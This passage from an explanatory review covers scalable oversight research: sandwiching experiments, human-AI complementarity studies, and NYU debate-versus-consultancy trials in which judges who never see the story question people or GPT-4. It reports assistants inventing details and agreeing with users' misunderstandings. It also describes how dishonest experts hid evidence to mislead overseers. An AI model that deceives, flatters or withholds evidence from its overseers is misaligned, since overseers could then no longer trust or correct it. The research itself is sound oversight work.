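The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers according to their confidence. Each participant's stated confidence goes to the option they chose, and the remainder is split equally among the other three. The four participants' probabilities for each option are then multiplied, and the option with the highest product wins. Suppose one person chooses A with 80% confidence, two choose B with 42% and one chooses C with 25%. The first person gives B about 6.7%, and each of the two who chose B gives A about 19.3%. The person at 25% gives every option the same probability, so has no influence. The product for A is 0.80 × 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.25, or about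 0.0075, and the product for B is 0.067 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.25, or about 0.0029, so A wins even though more people chose B.

### How participants questioned the assistant

Participants each wrote several pages of notes. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on facts but to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question itself, which helped them avoid accepting a wrong answer too early. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to expose inconsistencies. The assistant usually accepted corrections, which helped when a participant had spotted an error, but it also went along with participants' own misunderstandings.

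On QuALITY, the most reliable strategy was to ask the model for a quote and then search the story for it. Even a paraphrase could contain a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that led to the right passage. Participants also used facts they had confirmed in their next question, for example by asking why a character was not at the party instead of whether he was there. They rarely reset the conversation, probably because of the time limit.

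One sample dialog concerns a space patrol captain who spends a night in a pleasure palace, and the question is what he lost by it besides money. The assistant said a pirate had escaped and cited a passage about a love letter that did not mention the pirate. The participant checked the options one at a time. When asked whether the captain gets mugged, the assistant said yes and then described a space battle. The participant still chose the correct option, that the captain had missed a call-out, been disciplined and lost his girlfriend.

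The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, and participants noticed that it made up details or relied on very weak evidence in the text. Barnes had expected honest debaters to have trouble with the same kind of question.

### Departures from the design

The experiment left out training by the non-experts and review by experts, both parts of Cotra's proposal. Bowman and colleagues think they lose little by using a fixed model, because reliable answers from a person and a model together are already valuable and could serve as training data. The lack of experts matters more, since nobody measured how well an expert could have done with the same model. The 90% for MMLU is the score its creators supposed a committee of experts would get, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from readers without a time limit.

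On MMLU, the model's scores also hardly fell between those of non-experts and experts. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average participant, and its best result only matched the pooled answers of four unaided people.

Excluding the two strongest participants made the design work as intended, but also made it harder to observe cases where the assistant does not help. Working alone, each of the two scored higher than the other four did with the assistant and a weighted vote. An organization that could find more people like them would have gained more by recruiting them than by using this form of oversight. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, though they could not fully rule out cheating.

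The interface also showed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. An overseer of a model that surpasses every expert would get no such feedback. The feedback does not seem to have taught participants much, since their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. But because of it, participants did not have to judge without an answer key whether a method was reliable enough to use.

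People's confident errors are the strongest reason not to rely on the technique. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 89 of the 100 QuALITY questions and 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 88% and 81% of those answers were right. About 11 of its 14 errors on QuALITY and 16 of its 22 on MMLU therefore came with maximum confidence, so a reviewer who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the mistakes. On MMLU, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy.

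Bowman and colleagues illustrate how this happens with a question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. Using the recommended method, the participant asked in fresh conversations whether the answer was laissez-faire and whether it was authoritarian. The assistant denied both, and the participant chose democratic leadership. In one conversation, the assistant ranked authoritarian leadership in the middle and laissez-faire last, but in the next it ranked authoritarian last. The method exposed this contradiction, but the participant did not act on it. The paper presents this as a case of misleading arguments, although the printed transcript marks the chosen answer as correct.

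### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

People may also have scored higher with the assistant by copying its answers without judging its arguments. Suppose a person knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for an expected score of 55%. If they instead copy the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 60% of those questions, their score rises to 76%. These figures are invented, but they are close to the MMLU results.

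In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this strategy in the original transcripts, which Bowman gave them. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. More questioning therefore did not go with better answers. This fits the idea that people answered what they knew and deferred otherwise, but it doesn't prove it, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The number of messages made no difference on QuALITY, where people may have combined their own skills with the model's in another way.

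Recchia and colleagues then chose questions participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions, one each from contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants received the strategies from the 2022 experiment as advice and talked with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer.

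Half of the participants first read an argument for each of the two options, much as in one round of debate. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the others' 69%. They did better on the questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked on 48 such questions and could search the web for about 20 minutes per question. They all saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and the answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. After their research, participants trusted GPT-4's answer more than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. A person who finds that one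 of the model's claims is true may take this as support for its conclusion.

Ten other people did the same task without any AI answer and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, but the group is too small to tell whether the AI's answer held people back.

This baseline is harder to beat than the consultancy used in most debate experiments, where the expert argues for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it prefers, so a judge who trusts it does as well as the model. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which an oversight technique had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

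### Questions that resist a web search

MMLU was a poor fit for sandwiching because some participants already knew the answers and nobody had measured expert performance. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), by David Rein and colleagues in the NYU group, addresses both problems. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and other people tested their difficulty. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts recognized in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field reached 34%, although they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and could use the web freely. Random guessing would score 25%.

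This is a gap in skill, which neither reading time nor a search engine closes. An oversight technique therefore has a lot of room to improve scores, since a perfect one would raise non-experts from 34% to at least the experts' level. The upper limit is less clear, because if experts miss a quarter to a third of the questions, the answer key may be wrong in some of the cases where a participant disagrees with it.

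Most tests of models now use the Diamond subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This selection removes many doubtful questions, but it also means that the 65% expert accuracy does not apply to the subset. The original experts scored 100% on Diamond because of how it was selected, so their score does not show how new experts would do. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, above the non-experts and well below the experts, as Cotra's design requires.

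### Correcting a model that is usually right

Several later studies test whether people can add anything to a model that outperforms them. As in sandwiching, the participants are lay people and the answer keys come from experts or curated datasets, but these studies also look for ways to combine separate human and model answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people and a model checked facts. Using the model's confidence to choose between their ratings gave better results than either alone. An assistant also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Bowman's participants had reached a similar conclusion, asking for facts and quotes before asking for an answer.

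*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much less to gain from combining human and model answers on a wider range of questions. It compared more than 420 lay participants with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On GPQA Diamond, individuals scored 38.3%, majority votes among several participants 44.3%, and the model 68.2%. On hard QuALITY questions, the scores were 51.5%, 61.1% and 80.6%. Across eight datasets, choosing between the human and model answers by confidence was 69.3% accurate, 0.4 points better than the model alone. The participants were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence differed too little between its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

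Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. People had therefore mostly learned to adopt the model's good suggestions.

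Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including agent plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be lying. Groups of three people scored 62.5% by vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%, but no rule tested came close to that. Even when the researchers picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

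One form of help showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, with reasons but without its confidence. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On the items Sonnet got right, it rose by 7.3 points. In another form, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where Gemini was wrong and rose by 11.5 points where it was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed with the first form and rose by two points with the second, even though people caught fewer errors. With help, they were also less likely to recognize unsafe plans.

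Shi and colleagues did not assign people to these groups as a controlled trial would, so they do not claim that the help caused the decline. Their measure still suits sandwiching better than overall accuracy does, because an oversight technique that makes people agree with a usually correct model will raise their accuracy while removing what they contribute as overseers.

### Steering a coding model

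Other researchers have applied sandwiching to work products instead of exam questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) study people who ask a model to build a website but cannot write a proper specification or check the code. The model may be a capable programmer and still build something the person did not want. To avoid judging whole programs, the researchers evaluate the requirements document that the model writes before the code.

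Their method breaks the request into a tree of topics, such as core functions and visual design. At each endpoint of the tree, the system asks the user to choose between or rank a few options, and the user may answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system condenses the replies into a preference, uses it to revise the rest of the tree, and moves to the next topic. After covering every topic, it writes the document. The score is the share of the user's true requirements that the document satisfies, so a document that meets 26 of 40 requirements scores 0.65.

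| Model writing the document | Coding tool without questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasize an improvement of up to 54%, which is Gemini's gain over free conversation. But free conversation gave worse results than asking no questions at all. Compared with the coding tool, the gain is 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude.

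These main results also involve hardly any people. Language models wrote the target documents from real websites, another model with access to the target document played the non-expert user, and a third model graded the results. The researchers checked the simulated user and the grader against human data and ran a smaller test with human users. Still, a simulated user that knows exactly what it wants is easier to question than a person who has not decided, and the method is supposed to help people who have difficulty stating what they want.

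### When models pass the experts

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, with 95.45% on September 1, 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 94.70%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer separate them. Such results are unlikely to be due to developers exaggerating, since Epoch AI, a research institute, compared developers' reported scores for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own tests and found that most agreed closely.

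At 95.45%, the model got 9 of the 198 questions wrong. A participant who copied its answers would therefore beat every technique people have tried on these questions, and a perfect overseer could add at most 4.5 points. Some of the nine may be errors in the answer key. Asking the model directly is enough on these questions, so it also no longer meets Bowman and colleagues' definition, which requires a model that has the necessary ability but performs much worse than experts when simply asked.

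The overseer's task also changes as models become more accurate. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people without help corrected about 37% of the model's errors. Someone who corrects errors at that rate improves on a model that is right 60% of the time as long as they overturn fewer than 24% of its correct answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, they must overturn fewer than 2%, because there are 19 correct answers for every error. A technique that worked on the 2022 assistant could therefore make a 2026 model's answers worse, even if the people using it were no worse at finding errors.

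One response is to find harder questions, as GPQA did after MMLU, but scores on GPQA rose from GPT-4's 39% to 95% within a few years. Another is to study an older or smaller model, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. This restores the gap between model and expert, but the findings then apply to a model that experts could have supervised anyway. Researchers have to assume that the findings carry over to stronger models, which may make fewer errors and defend those errors better.

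Experts may also be able to partly judge an answer when none of them can answer the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes collecting statements that a particular option is wrong, which a specialist in one field can sometimes make with confidence. Suppose specialists rule out one wrong option per four-option question, and each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. When the model's answer is wrong, it will match the ruled-out option a third of the time. If 5% of its answers match, the model is wrong on about 15% of the questions, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate this. The estimate depends on the assumption that wrong options are equally likely to be ruled out, and it does not identify most of the errors.

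Tasks like the one Zhou and colleagues chose avoid part of the problem, because users are still right about what they want even when the model knows more than they do. Debate experiments that hide the text from the judge maintain the gap in another way, because the judge still has to work out who is right, no matter how well the debaters could answer the question themselves.

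## Live debates between people at NYU

In 2023, Julian Michael, Salsabila Mahdi, David Rein and four colleagues at NYU, including Bowman, ran debates in which the judge never saw the story. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. People wrote the arguments in the main experiment, and GPT-4 wrote them in a smaller one. Michael and colleagues consider the design a variant of sandwiching in which human debaters stand in for a future AI system that knows more than the person overseeing it.

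### How a debate ran

The judge first read the question and two possible answers, gave a probability for each, and could add a comment. Two debaters, who had read the whole story and could consult it throughout, then argued for the answers the researchers had randomly assigned to them. They wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. In later rounds the judge wrote first, then debater A, then debater B.

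A debater had 750 characters per turn, and at most 250 of them could be certified quotes, which the software highlighted in yellow. Debaters could also describe the plot in their own words, but the judge could check these descriptions only by asking for quotes. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so the two debaters' quotes in one round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

After each round, the judge revised the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue. The judge received the two speeches together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have given them away. When the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the final decision. All three participants then learned the correct answer and filled out a survey.

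The researchers settled on these rules during pilots in the autumn of 2022. In some pilots, the judge only read, and the debate continued until both debaters agreed to stop. These debates confused judges, and nobody addressed their basic misunderstandings. The debates also often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who had not read the story. Simultaneous openings are harder for the dishonest debater, who has to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one.

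The rules also differ from the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues let the agents choose their own answers and wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that exactly one debater defended the correct one, and asked judges only to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. An honest person can misread a story, so a false statement is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than it would be from a perfect debater. Judges still usually decided against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. In at least one debate, the debater with the correct answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

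Consultancy followed the same procedure with a single expert, who had 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotes.

### How the judges earned their scores

Judges tried to maximize their average score over all their debates. The score for one debate was

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never positive, and 0 is the best possible.

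A judge who leaves both answers at 50% and stops at once scores log₂(0.5) = −1, whichever answer is correct. A judge who continues twice and ends at 90% for one answer scores log₂(0.9) − 0.10, or about −0.25, if that answer is correct, and log₂(0.1) − 0.10, or about −3.42, if it is wrong. A judge who is right nine times out of ten in such cases averages about −0.57, which is better than the −1 from stopping at 50%.

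This rule heavily penalizes overconfidence, and judges get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Before the penalty for length, a judge who always ends at 99% confidence scores −6.64 for every mistake and has to be right 85% of the time just to average −1. A judge who is right 84% of the time and always says 84% averages −0.63.

The judge's score included a penalty for length because, in an unlimited debate, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story and the judge would no longer need them. The researchers set the penalty at 0.05 so that a judge at 90% would still gain by continuing if another round raised that confidence by only two percentage points. Debaters scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their answer, with no length penalty, because a penalty would have rewarded debaters who expected to lose for losing quickly.

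Nineteen people, all NYU employees at the time, each worked as both debater and judge. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning and argumentation for six years. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores. Three leaderboards ranked them as judges, as debaters for the correct answer and as debaters for the wrong one. No one judged more than one question about the same story. The group met regularly to discuss debates that judges had gotten wrong.

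### One question, four sessions

Michael and colleagues published the transcripts for one question they ran in all four conditions, which were debate and consultancy, each with either people or GPT-4 as the experts. They chose the question as an illustration, so the outcomes are not typical, but the transcripts show how the formats differ.

In the story, "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm. The question is why he sells them. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

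In the debate between people, the dishonest debater had a strong quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans, who say that a fat little Russian framed them. After the opening statements, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer and asked how the framing had worked. In the third round, the honest debater quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice, which he had stolen, in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story than the dishonest debater's and that the dishonest debater had not disputed it, and ended 99% confident in the correct answer.

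The human consultant defended the wrong answer with the same quote about a disturbance. The judge questioned the consultant over eleven rounds, at one point asking for the first and last 500 characters of the story. When the judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would cite, the consultant mentioned the arrest but called it a hard case to make. The consultant never quoted the line about the stolen car. The judge suspected that evidence was missing but still ended with 60% confidence in the wrong answer.

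The two GPT-4 debaters repeated the quote about a disturbance in most of their speeches and never gave a clear account of the plot. After seven rounds, the judge wrote that the debate had become circular and ended it with 65% confidence in the correct answer, up only slightly from 60% at the start. The GPT-4 consultant, arguing for the correct answer, persuaded its judge in three rounds.

### Results

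The study produced 413 sessions. The calibration errors in the table are in percentage points and refer to the judges' final probabilities.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Rounds | New quoted characters per round | Calibration error | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 17 | −1.24 |
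| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 17 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates were ten percentage points more accurate than judges of human consultancies. Errors in the answer key limit how accurate judges can be. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct, and Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%. One question asks for the specialties of two doctors. The story says they are medicine and surgery, but neither answer choice was right. The debater assigned the answer marked wrong admitted at the start that neither was right, and argued about what the question writer must have been thinking.

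Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, so judges did not succeed by reading large parts of it. Michael and colleagues also report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, measured by the average number of rounds. The difference in text was smaller because debaters used more of their allowance. Based on the averages per round, the experts wrote roughly 3,600 characters in a debate and 4,000 in a consultancy.

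Consultants quoted more per round than debaters did. The researchers suspect this is because a judge has little reason to believe a consultant's unsupported claims, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility if the opponent cannot refute it. The judge in "The Cool War" reasoned this way. But this reasoning is reliable only if the opponent reliably rebuts false claims, and in five of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the researchers noted that the honest debater had failed to respond to the other side.

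Only human debates gave a better average score than the −1 a judge could get by declaring 50% and leaving. Judges in the other three conditions were right 74% to 80% of the time but still averaged below −1, mostly because they were too confident when they were wrong. The penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2. A judge who was right in 74% of consultancies and always declared 74% confidence would have averaged about −0.83 before the penalty.

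Below 90% confidence, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, and judges of human consultancies overconfident. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in every condition. When judges of human debates gave an answer at least 95%, they were right 88% of the time. Bowman had hoped that when debate failed, it would end in a draw instead of a confident mistake. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk he gave a few weeks after the results came out in 2023, he said that judges had confidently chosen the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. This worried him because the students had come in for several hours a week over several months and had talked at length about how to judge carefully, so he saw no easy way to make the method much more reliable.

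Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this spread is probably chance, since each judge saw only a limited number of debates. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the data and estimated that about two thirds of judges have a true accuracy between roughly 79% and 90%.

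### Where the judges went wrong

Judges mostly believed consultants, and dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time despite being questioned. Judges were right in 74% of all human consultancies, so they must have been right in close to 90% of those with an honest consultant.

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong decision and labeled the causes, often more than one per session. The percentages they report correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

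| Cause of the wrong decision | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert played to a false intuition of the judge | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest debater did not respond to the opponent | 21% | – |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
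| Question was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In consultancy, the most common problem was evidence the judge never saw. A dishonest consultant can claim that nothing in the story supports the other answer, and the judge has to guess where to look. Careful judges learned to ask the consultant to extend particular quotes by line number, fill the gaps between two quotes, or quote parts of the story that had not yet come up, sometimes at random. One story was about people who have their bodies altered to live on other planets. The consultant argued that the main benefit was superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the advantages of altered bodies. The judge kept asking for the text after that phrase. That text described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by living as altered workers, which supported the correct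 answer. Michael and colleagues describe the judge's success as unusual.

With two debaters, the honest one has a reason to supply such evidence without being asked, so the typical mistakes are different. In 11 of the 24 wrong debates, the story contained better evidence than the honest debater used. In eight of them, the judge stopped after the first round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. One judge wrote that the argument for the correct answer seemed weak and that a follow-up was unlikely, and ended the debate at 70% for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest making judges wait one more round in such cases. They also suspect that the effort of judging another round discouraged judges from continuing, in addition to the 0.05 penalty, which would explain why they stopped earlier than was optimal under the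 scoring rule.

Barnes had expected debates about stories to fail because readers often can't say which impressions led them to an interpretation. This seems to have been a minor problem. The researchers attributed only one incorrectly judged debate and two incorrectly judged consultancies to the text implying the correct answer without stating it. However, they used only questions that every untimed reader in the original dataset had answered correctly, which excludes many questions on which readers' impressions differ.

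Michael and colleagues also saw no serious problem with obfuscated arguments. Debaters can back claims about a story with quotes, and the stories are short enough for opponents to know well, so it is hard to build a long argument whose flaw nobody can find. The physics debates at OpenAI had no such text to check claims against, and the dishonest debaters there were trying to find the limits of the method. Michael and colleagues accept that their own dishonest debaters may have given up too soon or missed strategies that would have beaten any honest opponent, so part of the judges' 84% accuracy could be due to weak opposition. They see no easy way to check this from the transcripts, because that would mean inventing a better lie and guessing whether the judge would have believed it.

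### What GPT-4's results say about skill

When GPT-4 was the expert, judges were about equally accurate in debates (78%) and consultancies (80%). GPT-4 debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it much lower for engaging with the opponent's arguments.

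GPT-4 was even worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the correct one. They could tell from a clumsy lie that the consultant was on the wrong side, but a weak honest argument left them in doubt. Judges soon learned to exploit this by asking the model to summarize the whole story or discuss the other answer, which often exposed the lie.

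When skilled people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Michael and colleagues infer that debate works better as debaters become more skilled, and that consultancy works worse as consultants become more skilled. Their error analysis supports this. A more skilled honest debater would use the evidence better, which should eliminate many of the errors in debate, and a more skilled dishonest consultant would hide the evidence better, which should increase the errors in consultancy. If they are right, debate becomes more useful relative to consultancy as oversight becomes harder.

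The numbers alone give weak support to this inference. Both changes are about six points, and with samples of this size each has a standard error of five to six points, so either could easily be due to chance. Even the combined change, from a two-point deficit for debate to a ten-point advantage, is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. The comparison also covers only two levels of skill, and the two kinds of expert differ in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4's bad lies may be better explained by OpenAI's training it to be helpful and honest than by a lack of ability. They add that better prompts might have produced better debates. The argument from the errors is also incomplete, since a more skilled dishonest debater would presumably mislead judges more often too. Michael and colleagues say that this requires further experiments, and Khan and colleagues later tested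 model debaters of several strengths.

### How firm the ten-point difference is

Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference between human debate and human consultancy. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Judges decided correctly in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0 to 21 percentage points for the advantage of debate. The benefit could therefore be large or negligible. If judges had been right in one more consultancy, the same test would have given p = 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

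The test also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they were not. The researchers ran several questions per story, and sometimes several sessions per question, to get more data from each reading of a story. The 96 human consultancies covered only about 61 questions. If some questions are harder than others, repeated sessions on the same question add less information than sessions on new questions would. The researchers found little sign that outcomes on the same story or question were unusually alike. They also fitted a model that accounts for variation between judges, and the difference was still barely significant (p = 0.0487).

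Timing is a more serious concern, because the researchers did not assign sessions to the four conditions at random over the same period. They collected debates from February to August 2023, but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the group of participants changed over that time. This could bias the comparison in either direction. By summer the judges had more general experience, which should have helped them in the consultancies. But they had practiced judging debates for months and were still learning how to question a lone consultant. The regular feedback sessions began late, so they dealt mostly with consultancy and GPT-4.

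The participants were also not typical overseers. All of the authors except Bowman took part as debaters and judges, and they knew what the experiment was meant to test. Judges could see whether one or two experts were arguing, so a judge who expected a consultant's deception to be hard to detect might have behaved differently in consultancies. Judges reported afterwards that consultancies felt considerably harder because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or withholding something.

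Almost all judges began without an opinion, and Michael and colleagues did not test whether debate still works when a judge has strong views to overcome. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later found that judges with prior beliefs about COVID-19 were more accurate after debates between language models than after consultancies. Michael and colleagues also used only one type of question, a caveat Michael mentioned in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

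### Why debate helped here and not in 2022

The two negative studies by Parrish and colleagues came from the same group as the live debates, used the same dataset, and also had people write the arguments, but they differed in nearly every other way.

| | Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Whole text for 90 seconds | Whole text for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only the debaters' quotes |
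| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted, with questions |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive student debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, over several months |
| Comparison | Text and quotes without arguments | Text and quotes without arguments | One expert with a randomly assigned answer |

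The last row matters most because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have the story and quotes from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one unreliable expert. Judges in the 2022 comparison condition saw quotes chosen by an advocate of each answer and could check them against the text. Judges in a consultancy saw only what one advocate chose to reveal, and half of those advocates were trying to mislead. Debate could therefore beat consultancy even if arguments add nothing for judges who already have quotes from both sides.

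The 2023 study had no baseline in which judges saw only quotes, so it did not test whether the rebuttals helped. Half of the errors in consultancy occurred because the judge lacked a crucial piece of evidence, which quotes from an advocate of the other answer might have supplied without any debate. The advantage of debate may therefore come mostly from having two people choose the evidence. The transcript of "The Cool War" suggests that the exchange did matter, since the honest debater quoted the stolen-car passage only after the judge asked how the framing worked, but this is a single example chosen by the researchers.

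Michael and colleagues attribute much of the difference to hiding the text, since the judges in 2022 could learn a lot by skimming it. Judges in the April study were right on more than 70% of the questions with the story and the snippets alone, so the arguments had less room to help. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on the debate. This might make arguments more useful in the 2023 design, but it applies to a consultant's arguments too, so it can't by itself explain why judges did better with two experts than with one.

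The researchers' other main explanation is that the exchange was open-ended. A writer who has one or two fixed turns can make a claim that nobody will get to refute. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater has to expect an answer to every lie and should tell fewer of them. Judges can also direct the debate towards whatever is confusing them. Greater length is probably not the reason, since the debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, little more than the two turns that failed to help in October 2022. The pilots without questions from the judge went worse, but the researchers report no accuracy figures for them and did not vary the judge's role in the main experiment.

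The skill of the debaters may also have mattered. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4, which argued badly, did the debating, and the 2022 writers had less practice answering opponents than members of a debate team. But the researchers who reread the October arguments gave them good marks, so the writers were not obviously incompetent. No one has had freelance writers debate under the 2023 rules or had the debate team write fixed arguments under the 2022 rules.

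Michael and colleagues say less about the skill of the judges, which differed at least as much. The 2023 judges also worked as debaters, so they knew from experience how to defend a wrong answer, and they learned from the group's discussions of past mistakes. The workers in the April 2022 study saw the correct answer after each question, but their accuracy rose by only about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. Untrained judges might benefit much less from live debate than the debate team did. There is some evidence for this from language models acting as judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

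Each of these explanations is plausible, and the studies can't separate them because the group changed everything at once. Separating them would take an experiment that randomly assigns the same judges and questions to live debate, fixed arguments, quotes alone and consultancy, with the story hidden from the judges in all four. That would show how much the evidence, the arguments and the exchange each contribute to the gain. It would not show whether judges with less training could do as well, or whether the results hold when judges lack the debaters' skills as well as their access to the text.

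## Language models arguing before human judges

Michael and colleagues compared skilled people with a less skilled GPT-4 and inferred that debate improves, and consultancy gets worse, as the experts become more skilled. Khan and colleagues, including Bowman, tested this using only language models as experts, which let them vary the experts' skill and run many more sessions. Their models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, date from late 2023 and are several generations old, but later experiments still use the study's protocols.

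### Fixed debates between copies of one model

Khan and colleagues used science fiction stories from QuALITY and hid them from the judges. Each question came with the correct answer and the best distractor. Two copies of the same model debated for three rounds, writing simultaneously. Each debater could write up to 150 words per turn, and a consultant could write up to 300. Software compared every quote with the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only verified quotes.

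People judged each protocol in two forms. In the static form they read a finished transcript, and in the interactive form they could comment or ask questions after each round. Because consultancy requires a questioner, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant in the static form.

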